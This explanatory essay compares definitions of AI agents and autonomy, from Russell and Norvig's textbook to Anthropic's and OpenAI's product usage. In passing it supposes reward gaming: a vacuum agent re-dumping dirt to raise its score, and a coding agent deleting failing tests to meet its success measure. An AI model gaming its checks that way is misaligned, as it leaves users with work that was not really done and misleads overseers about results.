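# Textbook definitions of an AI agent and whether autonomy comes in degrees

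## How AI textbooks define an agent

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them. This definition covers people, animals and robots, and in most textbooks it also covers thermostats. Software companies have recently begun to use "AI agent" much more narrowly, to mean a program in which a large language model (software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text and computer code) works out its own steps and carries out a task with little human help. Both uses involve some idea of autonomy, but researchers, companies and lawmakers disagree about what autonomy means, whether it comes in degrees, and how to measure it.

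### Percepts, actions and the agent function

The best-known definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a university textbook first published in 1995. *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of the third edition, defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as" using sensors to perceive its surroundings and actuators to affect them. A person's sensors include eyes and ears, and their actuators include hands, legs and a voice. A software agent receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets as input, and it acts by writing files, sending packets or displaying output on a screen.

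Their teaching example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. A percept is one item of input at a given instant, such as [A, Dirty], and the percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far. The agent's choice of action can depend on the whole of that sequence but not on anything it hasn't perceived. The agent function is the rule that assigns an action to every possible percept sequence. Roli, in *Intelligent agents*, a revision of the book's lecture slides, writes it as f : P* → A, where P* is the set of all percept sequences and A is the set of actions. For a cleaner that sucks when its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square, the table of the function begins like this:

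| Percepts so far | What the cleaner does next |
| --- | --- |
| [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| [B, Dirty] | Suck |
| [A, Clean] | Right |
| [B, Clean] | Left |
| [A, Dirty], [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Clean], [B, Dirty] | Suck |

With four possible percepts, the table has 4 sequences of length one, 16 of length two and 64 of length three, and a table for every sequence of up to ten percepts has about 1.4 million rows. The agent program is the code that runs and produces this behaviour, and here it fits on one line. Russell and Norvig (1995) made the same point in *Intelligent Agents*, the first edition's version of the chapter, with the square-root key of a calculator. The agent function pairs each number x that a user types with the number the calculator should display. The program is a short loop that uses Newton's method. It starts with the guess z = 1 and keeps replacing z with z − (z² − x)/(2z)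 until z² is close enough to x. Russell and Norvig put the table for a chess-playing agent at about 35¹⁰⁰ entries, so in practice someone has to find a compact program.

The agent function describes an agent's behaviour from the outside. In principle, an observer could reconstruct it by giving the agent every possible percept sequence and recording what it does. If the agent acts partly at random, the observer has to repeat each trial many times and record how often each action occurs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from rewards, call such a rule a policy, whether it determines the action or only the probability of each action.

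### Success and rationality

Russell and Norvig judge how well the cleaner does its job with a performance measure, an outside standard that scores the sequence of states the environment passes through. They insist on scoring the environment because an agent that graded itself could reach a perfect score by deluding itself. Designers can easily choose the wrong measure. If the designer rewards the amount of dirt picked up in an eight-hour shift, the cleaner can maximise its score by picking up the dirt, dumping it on the floor and picking it up again. Awarding one point per clean square per time step is closer to what the designer wanted.

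A rational agent, in their definition, selects for each percept sequence the action that it can expect to maximise the performance measure, given that sequence and whatever knowledge its designer built in. In symbols, it picks the action a that maximises

E[ M | p₁, …, pₜ, K, a ]

where M is the score for the whole run, p₁ to pₜ are the percepts so far, K is the built-in knowledge, and the agent chooses its later actions by the same rule. The E stands for expected value, and it matters. Russell and Norvig imagine a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend and dies under a cargo door that has fallen off an airliner. He acted rationally, since he had no way of perceiving the door.

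Whether the simple cleaner is rational depends on the task. Suppose it gets one point per clean square per step over 1,000 steps, it knows the layout but not where the dirt is, and clean squares stay clean. Russell and Norvig claim that no other agent has a higher expected score under these conditions. If the cleaner also loses a point for every move, the same program is no longer rational. Once both squares are clean, it keeps moving between them and nets one point per step, while an agent that stopped would get two.

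### A tool for analysing systems

Almost anything with an input and an output fits the definition of an agent, and Russell and Norvig are open about this. They call the notion "a tool for analyzing systems" and deny that it sorts everything there is into things that are agents and things that aren't. Their example is a pocket calculator. One could view it as an agent that chooses to display "4" when it receives the percept sequence "2 + 2 =", but doing so would hardly help anyone understand calculators. In 1995 the same caveat came with a clock, which they called a degenerate agent because its percept sequence is empty. (The calculator also appears in that edition, as the square-root agent, but there it is a perfectly good illustration and nobody apologises for it.)

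They therefore propose usefulness as the test. They place AI at the end of a spectrum where artefacts have significant computational resources and tasks require nontrivial decisions, but they don't say where on it agents begin. Teachers still use the passage. In the university course *Environments & Agents*, Weeger asks students whether a calculator is an agent and answers "technically yes", adding that the framing doesn't help with design.

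Russell and Norvig's first chapter, *Introduction*, defines an agent as "just something that acts", from the Latin *agere*, to do. Every computer program does something, so the chapter adds a more demanding list of what people expect from a computer agent: it should operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. The vacuum cleaner doesn't fully fit this list. It perceives and persists but never adapts or creates a goal, yet Russell and Norvig treat it as an agent and, in the right task, a rational one. The list makes more sense as a description of the agents that AI researchers hope to build than as a set of requirements for being an agent, but that reading leaves open the objection that every program qualifies.

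### Where the goal comes from

Textbooks largely agree that an agent perceives and acts in a loop, but they differ more about its goal. For Russell and Norvig, the goal belongs to the outside standard used to judge the agent, and the agent need not represent it. In another standard textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth say that what an agent does depends on its goals and preferences, along with its prior knowledge, its past experience, the stimuli it receives and the actions it can carry out.

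Their definition is at least as broad. *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, from the second edition, lists worms, dogs, thermostats, aeroplanes, companies and countries among its examples of agents. The third edition's *Agents Situated in Environments* explains why a thermostat counts. The thermostat senses the room and turns a heater on or off. Its designer has embedded in it a preference for a pleasant temperature, even though the thermostat arguably does not know that it has this preference.

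Poole and Mackworth call agents with preferences or goals purposive, and call all other agents "nature". They treat purposiveness as a modelling assumption that may or may not be appropriate, rather than as a fact about the system. It makes sense to model a sniffer dog as purposive when planning a drug search, but in another application a dog may just be part of the environment. Russell and Norvig make a similar concession about agency itself with the phrase "can be viewed as".

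A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferable outcomes. According to Weeger, the designer specifies the performance measure from outside, while an agent uses a utility function internally to choose between actions. Some agents, such as the two-square cleaner, have a performance measure but no utility function, because they follow a fixed rule without comparing outcomes.

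Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, start from a narrower idea. In their chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* the agent is "the learner and decision maker", and the environment is everything outside it. At each time step t the agent receives a representation of the environment's state, Sₜ, and selects an action, Aₜ. One step later it receives a number, the reward Rₜ₊₁, and finds itself in a new state. The interaction produces a sequence:

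S₀, A₀, R₁, S₁, A₁, R₂, S₂, A₂, R₃, …

The agent tries to maximise the expected total of future rewards. In the simplest case, this total is Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + Rₜ₊₂ + … + R_T, where T is the final step. Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They offer this strong claim as a hypothesis that has proved useful in practice.

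A thermostat with a fixed rule is not an agent of this kind because it learns nothing. The vacuum cleaner could become one if its designer replaced its rule with a reward of one point per clean square and let it learn what to do by trial and error. The designer would still have to choose a reward that leads to the intended behavior. Sutton and Barto warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces but lose the game. They treat the calculation of the reward as part of the environment, even when it happens inside a robot's body, because the agent must not be able to change its own task at will. On their account, the exact boundary between agent and environment depends partly on purpose.

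### Weak and strong notions of agency

By the mid-1990s, "agent" had enough competing uses to worry people in the field. In *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the research, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) repeat the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers in the same way that "what is intelligence?" embarrasses AI researchers. They thought the lack of an agreed definition did little harm as long as people were building useful things, but they feared that "agent" could become a noise word. They proposed separating two notions of an agent.

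On the weak notion, an agent is a hardware or software system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct intervention by humans or others, and has some control over its actions and internal state
- social ability: it exchanges messages with other agents, and possibly with people, in some language for the purpose
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in time to changes there
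- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals and does not merely respond

This is stricter than Russell and Norvig's definition, since the two-square cleaner has nobody to communicate with and a calculator never takes the initiative. But it isn't very demanding in practice. Wooldridge and Jennings suggest picturing an agent as a kind of background process on a computer, and they quote Genesereth and Ketchpel, who say an agent can be as simple as a subroutine but is typically larger.

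Under the strong notion, an agent has the four properties, and its designers also describe or build it using the mental concepts of knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge and Jennings address the worry that this is anthropomorphic with an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham. One can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes that we want current. This description is consistent with everything the switch does, but most adults would find it absurd. Shoham explains that it "does not buy us anything", because we already have a simpler mechanical account of the switch. For a complicated computer system, a mechanical account may exist but be useless for everyday prediction, and then describing the system in terms of beliefs and wants can be useful.

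Wooldridge and Jennings ultimately define an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires mental vocabulary. So even the strong notion depends on how convenient a description is. The calculator caveat is similar, but it concerns descriptions in terms of percepts and actions.

### Acting, and acting for someone else

All of these definitions use "agent" to mean something that acts. In everyday English the word more often means someone who acts for another, as an estate agent acts for a seller. The two meanings are independent. Russell and Norvig, for example, discuss the dung beetle as an agent, although it acts on no one's behalf. Wooldridge and Jennings list "benevolence", the assumption that an agent will always try to do what others ask of it, among the optional attributes that some researchers add, but it is not part of either of their notions of agency.

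Autonomy is more central in company definitions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and contrasts them with conventional software, which helps users do the work themselves. OpenAI's *Agents*, a page for developers, uses the same phrase and adds a language model that makes the decisions, tools for gathering information and taking actions, and guardrails that limit both. OpenAI's *Building agents* does not count a chatbot that only answers questions as an agent. Russell and Norvig would, since they explicitly include programs whose whole environment is keyboard input and characters on a screen.

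Anthropic's *Building effective agents* instead distinguishes agents from workflows by what determines the steps. In a workflow, large language models (LLMs) and tools follow code paths that a programmer set in advance, while in an agent the model directs its own process and tool use. Agents are often simple to implement, "typically just LLMs using tools based on environmental feedback in a loop". The programmer Simon Willison praised *Building effective agents* for stating a definition at all, since most people who talk about agents seem to assume that everyone else shares theirs. Willison (2025) later settled on "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal" and complained that OpenAI was adding to the confusion with vaguer wording.

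I think Willison has a point, because the two companies' tests can give different results. A script that calls a language model at the same three steps every night to sort a user's invoices works independently on that user's behalf, but the model chooses none of the steps. A model that plays a video game for an experiment may choose all of its steps without acting on anyone's behalf. Anthropic's test distinguishes these cases, while OpenAI's shorter formula doesn't. In the product sense, then, an AI agent is a language model that chooses its own steps and tool calls to carry out a task, which makes the invoice script a workflow.

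### A coding agent

The most common example is a coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes what may happen when a user types "fix the failing tests". The agent runs the tests, reads the error messages, searches for the relevant files, reads and edits them, and runs the tests again. The model chooses each step based on the last result, rather than following an order set by a programmer. A surrounding program, called the harness, supplies the tools and passes the results back to the model.

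The textbook terms apply fairly well to a coding agent. Its percepts are the user's request, the contents of files and the output of commands. Its actions are edits, commands and messages to the user. The agent program is the model plus the harness, and it does not keep the whole percept sequence. When the conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the harness replaces it with a summary, which can lose detailed instructions from early on.

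The performance measure is harder to choose. If it is the number of failing tests, an agent could score perfectly by deleting the tests, much as the vacuum cleaner could by dumping its dirt. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the ordinary loop ends when the model judges that it has completed the task or needs more information from the user. This is close to the self-grading that Russell and Norvig ruled out as a measure of success. The user can instead set a condition in advance, such as a certain score on a speed test for a web page. Each time the agent tries to stop, a separate model checks the condition and sends the agent back to work if it hasn't been met, until the agent runs out of attempts.

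A coding agent may also have to ask before it acts. In Manual mode, Claude Code requests approval for file edits and shell commands. In Accept edits mode, it edits files and runs a few common file commands without asking, but still requests approval for other commands. OpenAI's Codex has a similar preset that lets it read files, make edits and run commands inside the working directory, but requires approval for edits elsewhere or for commands that need the network. Claude Code's Auto mode replaces most approval requests with a classifier, a program that reviews actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. In recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in Auto mode, and the user can switch modes with a keystroke, without changing the model or the task.

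## Whether these definitions separate agents from ordinary software

In the 1990s, people working on autonomous agents often had to explain to colleagues why an agent was not simply a computer program. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) conceded that the standard textbook definition did not adequately explain the difference, and proposed their own. Their recurring test case was a payroll program, which they considered clearly ordinary software.

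### Sensing, acting and payroll

Russell and Norvig's definition does not limit what counts as an environment, as perceiving or as acting. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output, then receiving input counts as sensing, producing output counts as acting, and every program is an agent. The payroll program senses the hours people have worked and acts by issuing their payslips. Franklin and Graesser concluded that a useful contrast between agents and programs requires a narrower meaning for at least one of these terms.

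Franklin and Graesser went through ten definitions then in use and found that few made clear whether a payroll program was an agent. Pattie Maes of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology required a complex, dynamic environment and a set of goals, but they couldn't tell whether this ruled the payroll program out. IBM required "some degree of independence" in working for a user, which left it unclear whether a payroll program that started itself on a certain day each month would qualify. Another definition required action in the real world, which excludes the payroll program along with all other software. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each writer had started from a few favourite examples and written a definition to fit them, and they admitted to doing the same.

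A definition can also be broad enough to include simple hardware. The 1994 survey *Agent Theories, Architectures, and Languages*, by Wooldridge and Jennings, considers defining an agent as anything that acts autonomously and rationally. Autonomy here means operating without direct intervention or guidance, and rationality means maximising performance according to some "valuation function". A transistor, essentially the simplest electronic switch, can qualify as an agent on this definition. Nobody guides it while it switches, and it is easy to invent a valuation function that gives it full marks, such as one point each time it passes current when its input is on or blocks current when its input is off.

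They also doubted that "action" was a solid enough idea to base a definition on. In an example they borrowed from the philosopher John Searle, one can say that in 1914 Gavrilo Princip pulled a trigger, fired a gun, killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand or started the First World War. All four descriptions seem equally valid. Likewise, one can say that the payroll program changes some bits in memory, prints a payslip or pays the staff. Only the last of these sounds much like acting on the world, yet the program is the same in each case.

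Yoav Shoham observed that AI researchers often reserve "agent" for "high-level" systems, which use symbolic representations and perhaps do something like explicit logical reasoning. This narrower usage excludes transistors and thermostats. Wooldridge and Jennings later rejected it because it also excludes Rodney Brooks's robots, which used neither but did impressive things by the standards of the field. They settled instead on the mental-vocabulary test that they repeated in 1995.

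### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Franklin and Graesser kept the idea of acting and added conditions to it. On their definition, an autonomous agent is a system that:

- is situated in an environment and is part of it
- senses that environment and acts on it
- does so over time
- pursues its own agenda
- acts in a way that affects what it senses later

The first condition makes agency depend on the environment, so a robot whose only sensors are cameras is not an agent in a dark room. The system must sense and act without needing anyone to feed it input or to interpret and use its output. "Over time" means that a software agent, once started, typically keeps running until it decides to stop. Goals that a designer built in can count as the system's agenda. The last condition requires the system's output to change the world in a way that affects its later input.

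The payroll program does not qualify as an agent because its output does not normally affect what it senses later, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma" until something calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document does not qualify for the same two reasons. A spell checker that corrects words as someone types might well be an agent, so a program's task alone doesn't determine whether it is one.

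A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It sits in a room, reads the temperature and switches the heater on and off all winter to keep the room at its set temperature, and the heat changes its next reading. They accept this result and also count bacteria as agents, remarking that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes". They expected their definition to fail in edge cases, and thought it covered too large a class to be useful without further conditions.

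However, the definition also has trouble with the payroll program. Many payroll programs keep a running total of the tax each employee has paid so far in the year. A program that writes this total in March reads it in April, so its output affects its later input. If it also schedules its own next run, as in the question about IBM's definition, nothing else has to call it. It is still idle for most of the month, but a thermostat in a warm room is also idle for long periods. With a stored total and a timer, the standard example of a non-agent arguably satisfies every condition, even though it is no more like the systems that Franklin and Graesser wanted to pick out.

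Franklin and Graesser also list nine properties of agents and say that every agent, by their definition, has the first four. One of the four is being goal-oriented, which they explain as not simply acting in response to the environment. A thermostat simply responds to its environment, so either it isn't an agent after all or the definition doesn't guarantee that agents are goal-oriented.

### Initiative, conversation and control

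The weak notion of agency in Wooldridge and Jennings's 1995 survey, *Intelligent Agents*, seems better at excluding thermostats, since it requires initiative and social ability as well as autonomy and reactivity. How much it excludes depends on how strictly one reads each property.

Agents are supposed to show initiative through goal-directed behaviour, but Michael Wooldridge points out in his 1999 textbook chapter, also called *Intelligent Agents*, that programmers produce goal-directed behaviour every time they write a procedure. A procedure has a pre-condition, which must hold when it starts, and a post-condition, its goal, which should hold when it ends. For a payroll procedure, the pre-condition might be that all the timesheets are in, and the post-condition that everyone's pay is correct. An ordinary procedure cannot cope if the pre-condition becomes false while it is running, or if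 there is no longer any reason to reach the goal. Wooldridge wants an agent to pursue a goal systematically but stop or change course when it should. He noted that few human managers balance the two well, and he considered building a system that does so an open problem.

Social ability raises a similar difficulty, because if exchanging data counts, almost any networked program is social. Wooldridge does not count the exchange of "bit streams" and requires negotiation and cooperation with others who have their own goals. The payroll program fails this stricter test, but so do many systems that people call agents.

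In *Applications of Intelligent Agents*, Jennings and Wooldridge explain autonomy by comparing agents with objects, the self-contained components from which programmers build much of their software. When one object invokes another's procedure, the second object can't control whether the procedure runs, but an agent that receives a request decides whether to act on it. This test is clearer than most, but a thermostat seems to fail it, since it can't decline to turn on the heater in a cold room. Jennings and Wooldridge still list the thermostat among autonomous systems, presumably because nobody has to operate it.

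They then explain that thermostats are agents but not intelligent agents, and say that they will use "agent" to mean "intelligent agent" from there on. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) discusses the same examples but does not call them agents, because they are not capable of flexible action. Lecture slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013) call them "simple (uninteresting) agents". These writers disagree only about whether the word "agent" should apply to the simplest cases, not about what a thermostat does.

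### Bent's minimum requirements

The question has come up again with large language models. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares two papers from the same AI conference that both use "agent" in their titles. One connects several language models in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and the other uses reinforcement learning to train agents for games such as hide and seek. Their methods have little in common. Bent proposes three requirements that a system must meet to be called an agent, and grades the systems that meet them on five dimensions.

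The system must have a measurable, meaningful and lasting effect on its environment. It must pursue an objective by planning and carrying out several steps, and adapt its goals to circumstances. The objective may come from outside, but reacting to the immediate input is not enough. The system must also maintain some representation of the state of its environment between interactions, update it, and use it to make decisions.

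Bent's requirements exclude simple chatbots, basic classifiers and static expert systems (programs that give advice from a fixed store of expert knowledge). An ordinary robot vacuum cleaner meets them because it stores a map and the location of its charging station, and combines steps such as navigating, cleaning and recharging. A basic thermostat does not meet them because it neither plans nor stores information.

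The requirements are stricter than Franklin and Graesser's, but Bent doesn't apply them consistently. Bent excludes static expert systems partly because they don't learn, yet learning is not among the three requirements, and Bent says the vacuum cleaner can't improve through experience either. Requiring adaptive goals is also a problem. A chess program can plan many moves ahead and keep track of the board, but its goal of winning never changes. Read literally, Bent's rule against "fixed optimization targets" would exclude one of the oldest examples of an artificial agent.

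The requirement that an agent have lasting effects on its environment also faces a counterexample. Suppose a language model spends an hour searching the web for a user, chooses each search based on the results of the last, drops lines of inquiry that lead nowhere and finally writes a report. It plans, adapts and keeps track of its progress, but it doesn't change the web. If its report counts as a lasting effect on the environment, a chatbot's answer seems to count too. Otherwise, the system isn't an agent, although most people in the industry would call it one.

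Bent treats a language model with tools as a "significant edge case", which counts as an agent if it has genuine effects, clear representations of state and goal-directed behaviour "beyond simple pattern matching". These criteria leave much to individual judgement, so two people who disagree about whether language models do anything beyond pattern matching will also disagree about whether a coding agent is an agent, even if they have watched it do the same work. Bent acknowledges that the field still needs quantitative measures to decide where the threshold lies.

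### Workflows and agents

Anthropic calls both workflows and agents "agentic systems" and distinguishes them by whether code or the model sets the steps. Several common designs fall between the invoice-sorting script, which is clearly a workflow, and the coding agent. In these designs, the model controls some of what happens next.

Anthropic classes routing, evaluator and orchestrator designs as workflows. In routing, a model sorts each input into a category and the program sends it down the matching path. A customer service system might send refund requests one way and technical questions another. In an evaluator design, one model drafts an answer and a second criticises it, and the second may also decide whether another search is worthwhile. In an orchestrator design, a central model splits a task into subtasks that nobody specified in advance and hands them to other models.

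The orchestrator is the hardest to classify as a workflow rather than an agent. The model decides what the subtasks are and how many there will be, and Anthropic's example is a coding product that makes complex changes to several files. The programmer fixes only the overall pattern of splitting, delegating and combining. But a programmer also fixes the overall pattern of a coding agent, in which a model picks a tool, reads the result and picks again. The two differ in how much the programmer fixes in advance, and Anthropic doesn't say how much can be fixed before a system no longer counts as an agent.

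A looser rule gives worse results. According to Bent, the software company LangChain counts as an agent any system that uses a language model to decide the control flow of an application, meaning the order in which its parts run. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, give a snippet of code for what they call a router:

`if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()`

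The model answers a single yes-or-no question and the program does the rest. This affects control flow, so it meets LangChain's definition, even if one path prints "hello" and the other prints "goodbye". Anthropic would call it a workflow. But suppose that a programmer puts the choice in a loop and attaches it to a heater:

```
while model("Keep going?") == "yes":
    if model(room_temperature()) == "too cold":
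        heater_on()
    else:
        heater_off()
```

The model now chooses among tools, gets feedback on its choices from the next reading, and decides when to stop. This matches Anthropic's description of an agent. The program therefore seems to be an agent in the product sense, even though the programmer has fixed both paths, because every coding agent also has a fixed list of tools, and this list is just short. The thermostat on the wall is not an agent in this sense, though it may switch the heater at the same moments.

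Russell and Norvig's distinction between the agent function and the agent program explains the result. The two heaters can have the same agent function, since they respond identically to every sequence of temperatures. But they run different programs, and Anthropic's line depends on the program, so an observer who could see only the room could not tell which side of the line a heater was on.

Some older software causes the opposite problem. Jennings and colleagues describe the planning systems of the 1970s, which took a description of the world, a list of possible actions and a goal, and worked out a new sequence of actions to reach the goal. Neither a programmer nor a language model chose those steps, so Anthropic's distinction doesn't cover such systems. That is reasonable enough in advice for people building products with language models, but it means the distinction can't serve as a general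 definition of an agent.

### Six systems compared

The table applies five tests to six systems. The payroll program is the plain version, without running totals or a timer. The backup script starts at the same time every night, copies the files that have changed since its last run, and records what it copied. The chatbot reply is one answer to one question. The fixed workflow is the invoice script, which sorts each invoice and then moves it out of the inbox. Some verdicts come directly from the sources: Franklin and Graesser ruled on payroll and thermostats, Bent on simple chatbots, and Anthropic on workflows and coding agents. The others come from applying the wording of each test.

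| System | Textbook definition | Franklin and Graesser | Weak notion | Bent | Workflow line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payroll program | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Doesn't apply |
| Thermostat | Agent | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Doesn't apply |
| Nightly backup script | Agent | Disputed | Not an agent | Not an agent | Doesn't apply |
| Single chatbot reply | Agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
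| Fixed workflow | Agent | Disputed | Not an agent | Not an agent | Not an agent |
| Coding agent | Agent | Agent | Disputed | Probably an agent | Agent |

The backup script is a difficult case for Franklin and Graesser because it senses and changes the file system, and its record of each run affects what it copies the next night. The remaining question is whether it acts over time. The script runs for a few minutes and stops, just as the payroll program does, but the script and the scheduler that starts it form a system that may have run for years. Franklin and Graesser describe a program called Sumpy that looked after files on a Unix computer, and they count its Back-Up component as an agent in its own right, partly because it ran continuously. Their definition roughly implies that a program for copying files becomes an agent when its author moves the timer from outside the program to inside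 it, which seems odd.

The invoice workflow gets the same verdict for the same reason. It empties the inbox that it will read the next night, and a scheduler starts it. The language model inside it doesn't affect the result of Franklin and Graesser's test, whereas Anthropic's definition requires one.

A single chatbot reply fails every test except the textbook one. Jennings and colleagues give a good reason for excluding it in their discussion of MYCIN, a well-known expert system. They concluded that MYCIN wasn't situated in an environment at all, because it got its information from a user and gave its advice to a user, who acted as a "middle man" between the program and the world. A longer conversation is a less clear case, because the chatbot's earlier replies become part of its later input. Mitchell and colleagues found companies using "agent" in their marketing even for systems that take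 one prompt and return one response.

Whether the coding agent meets the weak notion depends partly on its settings. Manual mode's approval requests are hard to reconcile with the requirement to operate without direct intervention. Auto mode fits that requirement better. Whether the agent shows initiative is debatable in either mode. It chooses its own steps once it has a task, but it ordinarily starts work only when someone asks, and Jennings and Wooldridge say that a proactive assistant "should not wait to be told what to do next".

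Whether the coding agent meets Bent's definition depends on its memory. Its edits last, and it works through several steps towards a goal, but the definition also requires its knowledge of the project to persist between interactions. The agent meets this requirement if an interaction is one message and its answer, because the harness keeps a record of the conversation. If an interaction is a whole session, the agent meets it only when the harness saves something for the next session.

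Bent's requirements and Anthropic's distinction between workflows and agents give the same result for every language-model system in the table, but this partly depends on which systems the table includes. The web researcher described above is an agent by Anthropic's distinction but possibly not by Bent's requirements. Bent counts the robot vacuum cleaner as an agent, and Anthropic's distinction doesn't apply to it.

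### Whether anyone needs a line

A defender of the textbook definition can reply that the first column of the table is not a problem, since Russell and Norvig never meant their definition to separate agents from ordinary software. Franklin and Graesser quote this caveat and largely agree with it. They think only mathematical concepts have sharp boundaries, and "agent" is a real-world concept. They proposed a definition anyway because they hoped it would help researchers name different kinds of agent and understand one another.

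This is a good reply on behalf of the textbook, since the definition does its job if it helps someone design a vacuum cleaner. But if everything with inputs and outputs qualifies, a buyer learns nothing about a product from hearing that it is an agent in the textbook sense. Citing Russell and Norvig's definition therefore can't show that a particular system is more than ordinary software.

It is less clear how much harm comes from having no line between agents and ordinary software. The 1999 chapter *Intelligent Agents* warns that without some definition, "agent" could lose all meaning, as "user friendly" did. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that there is still no standard definition, which they think causes problems for researchers and users. Researchers may use "agent" for systems that call tools, systems that pursue an objective over many steps and systems that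 adapt over time, although each needs a different kind of evaluation. This makes results hard to compare or reproduce. Users may form the wrong expectations. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some people misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent, and hesitated to give it instructions because they didn't know how far it would go.

An agreed definition might not clear up the confusion found in that study. A person using a coding agent needs to know whether it will ask before running a command, and two systems that both count as agents can differ on this, as can one system on two different settings. The argument from evaluation is stronger, though it may be more a reason to describe each system better than to define which systems count as agents. Lassiter and Bent describe the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that evaluates agents under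 common conditions on nine benchmarks in areas such as web navigation and software engineering. They complain that its benchmarks measure particular skills and not the components of agency, but a developer choosing a coding agent may want to know about those skills.

Attempts to separate agents from ordinary software also have drawbacks. Bent considers the objections that a stricter definition could exclude useful research and that a large, scattered field won't change its vocabulary on request. Bent answers that researchers can adopt the framework as far as they find it useful, and recommends that they state which agent-like properties their systems have and to what degree. They could do this without accepting the three minimum requirements. But if a law applies only to agents, a court has to decide whether a particular system counts as one.

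Anthropic's distinction is useful even though the boundary between workflows and agents is unclear, because developers have to prepare for different problems with each. A workflow is more predictable and suits tasks whose steps a programmer can write down in advance. An agent suits tasks whose steps nobody can predict, but it costs more to run and an early error can lead to others, so Anthropic advises extensive testing in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes do no lasting damage. A developer with an orchestrator system can decide how much testing it needs by looking at how much the model controls, whether the system is called a workflow or an agent.

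## What "autonomy" means and in what sense it has degrees

How much a model controls is only one of the things that people mean by its autonomy. The journal *BioSystems* once devoted a special issue to the concept, and Boden (2008), in *Autonomy: What is it?*, warned its readers not to expect the various clarifications to be equivalent, or even consistent with one another. Researchers who write about agents use the word in at least four senses:

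- independence from the designer: the system's behaviour comes from its own experience and not from built-in knowledge
- independence from the operator: the system runs without human intervention
- independence from the environment: the system's own state, and not its surroundings, fixes what it does next
- independence in goals: the system can set or change its own goals

An ordinary wall clock has some of these and not others. It runs for months without anyone touching it, and nothing in the room affects it. But its manufacturer determined everything it does, and it has no goals of its own.

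### Independence from the designer

In *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their 1995 textbook, Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous "to the extent that its behavior is determined by its own experience". The rest of its behaviour comes from knowledge the designer built in. They illustrate a lack of autonomy with an imaginary clock. Its manufacturer knows that the owner will fly from California to Australia on a certain date, and builds in a mechanism to move the hands by six hours at the right moment. The clock shows the correct time on arrival, but the intelligence seems to belong to the designer.

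Russell and Norvig note in a footnote that "autonomous" has also come to mean "not under the immediate control of a human", as in "autonomous land vehicle", and they describe their own sense as stronger. Jennings and colleagues, who prefer this more familiar sense, also call Russell and Norvig's stronger. The word "stronger" is misleading if it suggests that a system that learns from experience must also run unsupervised. A robot could learn from every move it makes while a person approves each move in advance.

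Russell and Norvig care about experience because an agent that relies on built-in assumptions works only while they hold. They describe a dung beetle that digs a nest, lays its eggs and fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance. If someone takes the ball away, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the nest. But they don't ask for complete autonomy from the start, since an agent with neither experience nor built-in knowledge could only act at random. Evolution gives animals enough reflexes to survive while they learn, and Russell and Norvig think designers should similarly give agents some built-in knowledge to start with.

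Russell and Norvig say that an agent that looks up every action in a table supplied by its designer has "no autonomy at all", even though its actions depend on everything it has perceived. Responding to percepts is therefore not enough for autonomy, and the agent has to learn. But if a learning agent never acts at random, someone with unlimited time could write out its agent function as a table. The table would produce the same action as the learner in every situation, including those where the learner corrects a mistaken assumption, yet on Russell and Norvig's account only the learner has any autonomy. Behaviour alone therefore can't establish an agent's independence from its designer, which depends on the agent program and where its contents came from.

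### A language model with frozen weights

It isn't obvious how to apply this definition to a coding agent. A developer trains a language model by setting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to input. Training begins with a long stage called pretraining, which uses huge amounts of text, and the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. The agent therefore has most of its programming knowledge before it receives its first request. It is highly independent of its designer if pretraining counts as the model's own experience, but much more like the clock if pretraining counts as built-in knowledge.

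What a language model learns in pretraining is arguably experience, because no programmer wrote down the model's knowledge of Python, and its developer may not be aware of some of it. Poole and Mackworth's *Agents Situated in Environments* lists prior knowledge separately from past experience, and under past experience it includes "other data" from which the agent can learn. The text used in pretraining seems to fit that description.

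On the other side, Bryson (2026) points out in *Limits of Autonomy* that deep learning systems, including the transformers behind today's language models, are also engineered. A developer chooses the data, the training method and when to stop training. Russell and Norvig's comparison with evolution is perhaps a better argument. They treat the dung beetle's routine as built in, although nobody wrote it down either, because the beetle has it from the start and doesn't learn it. By the same reasoning, whatever a model learned before it went into use is built in.

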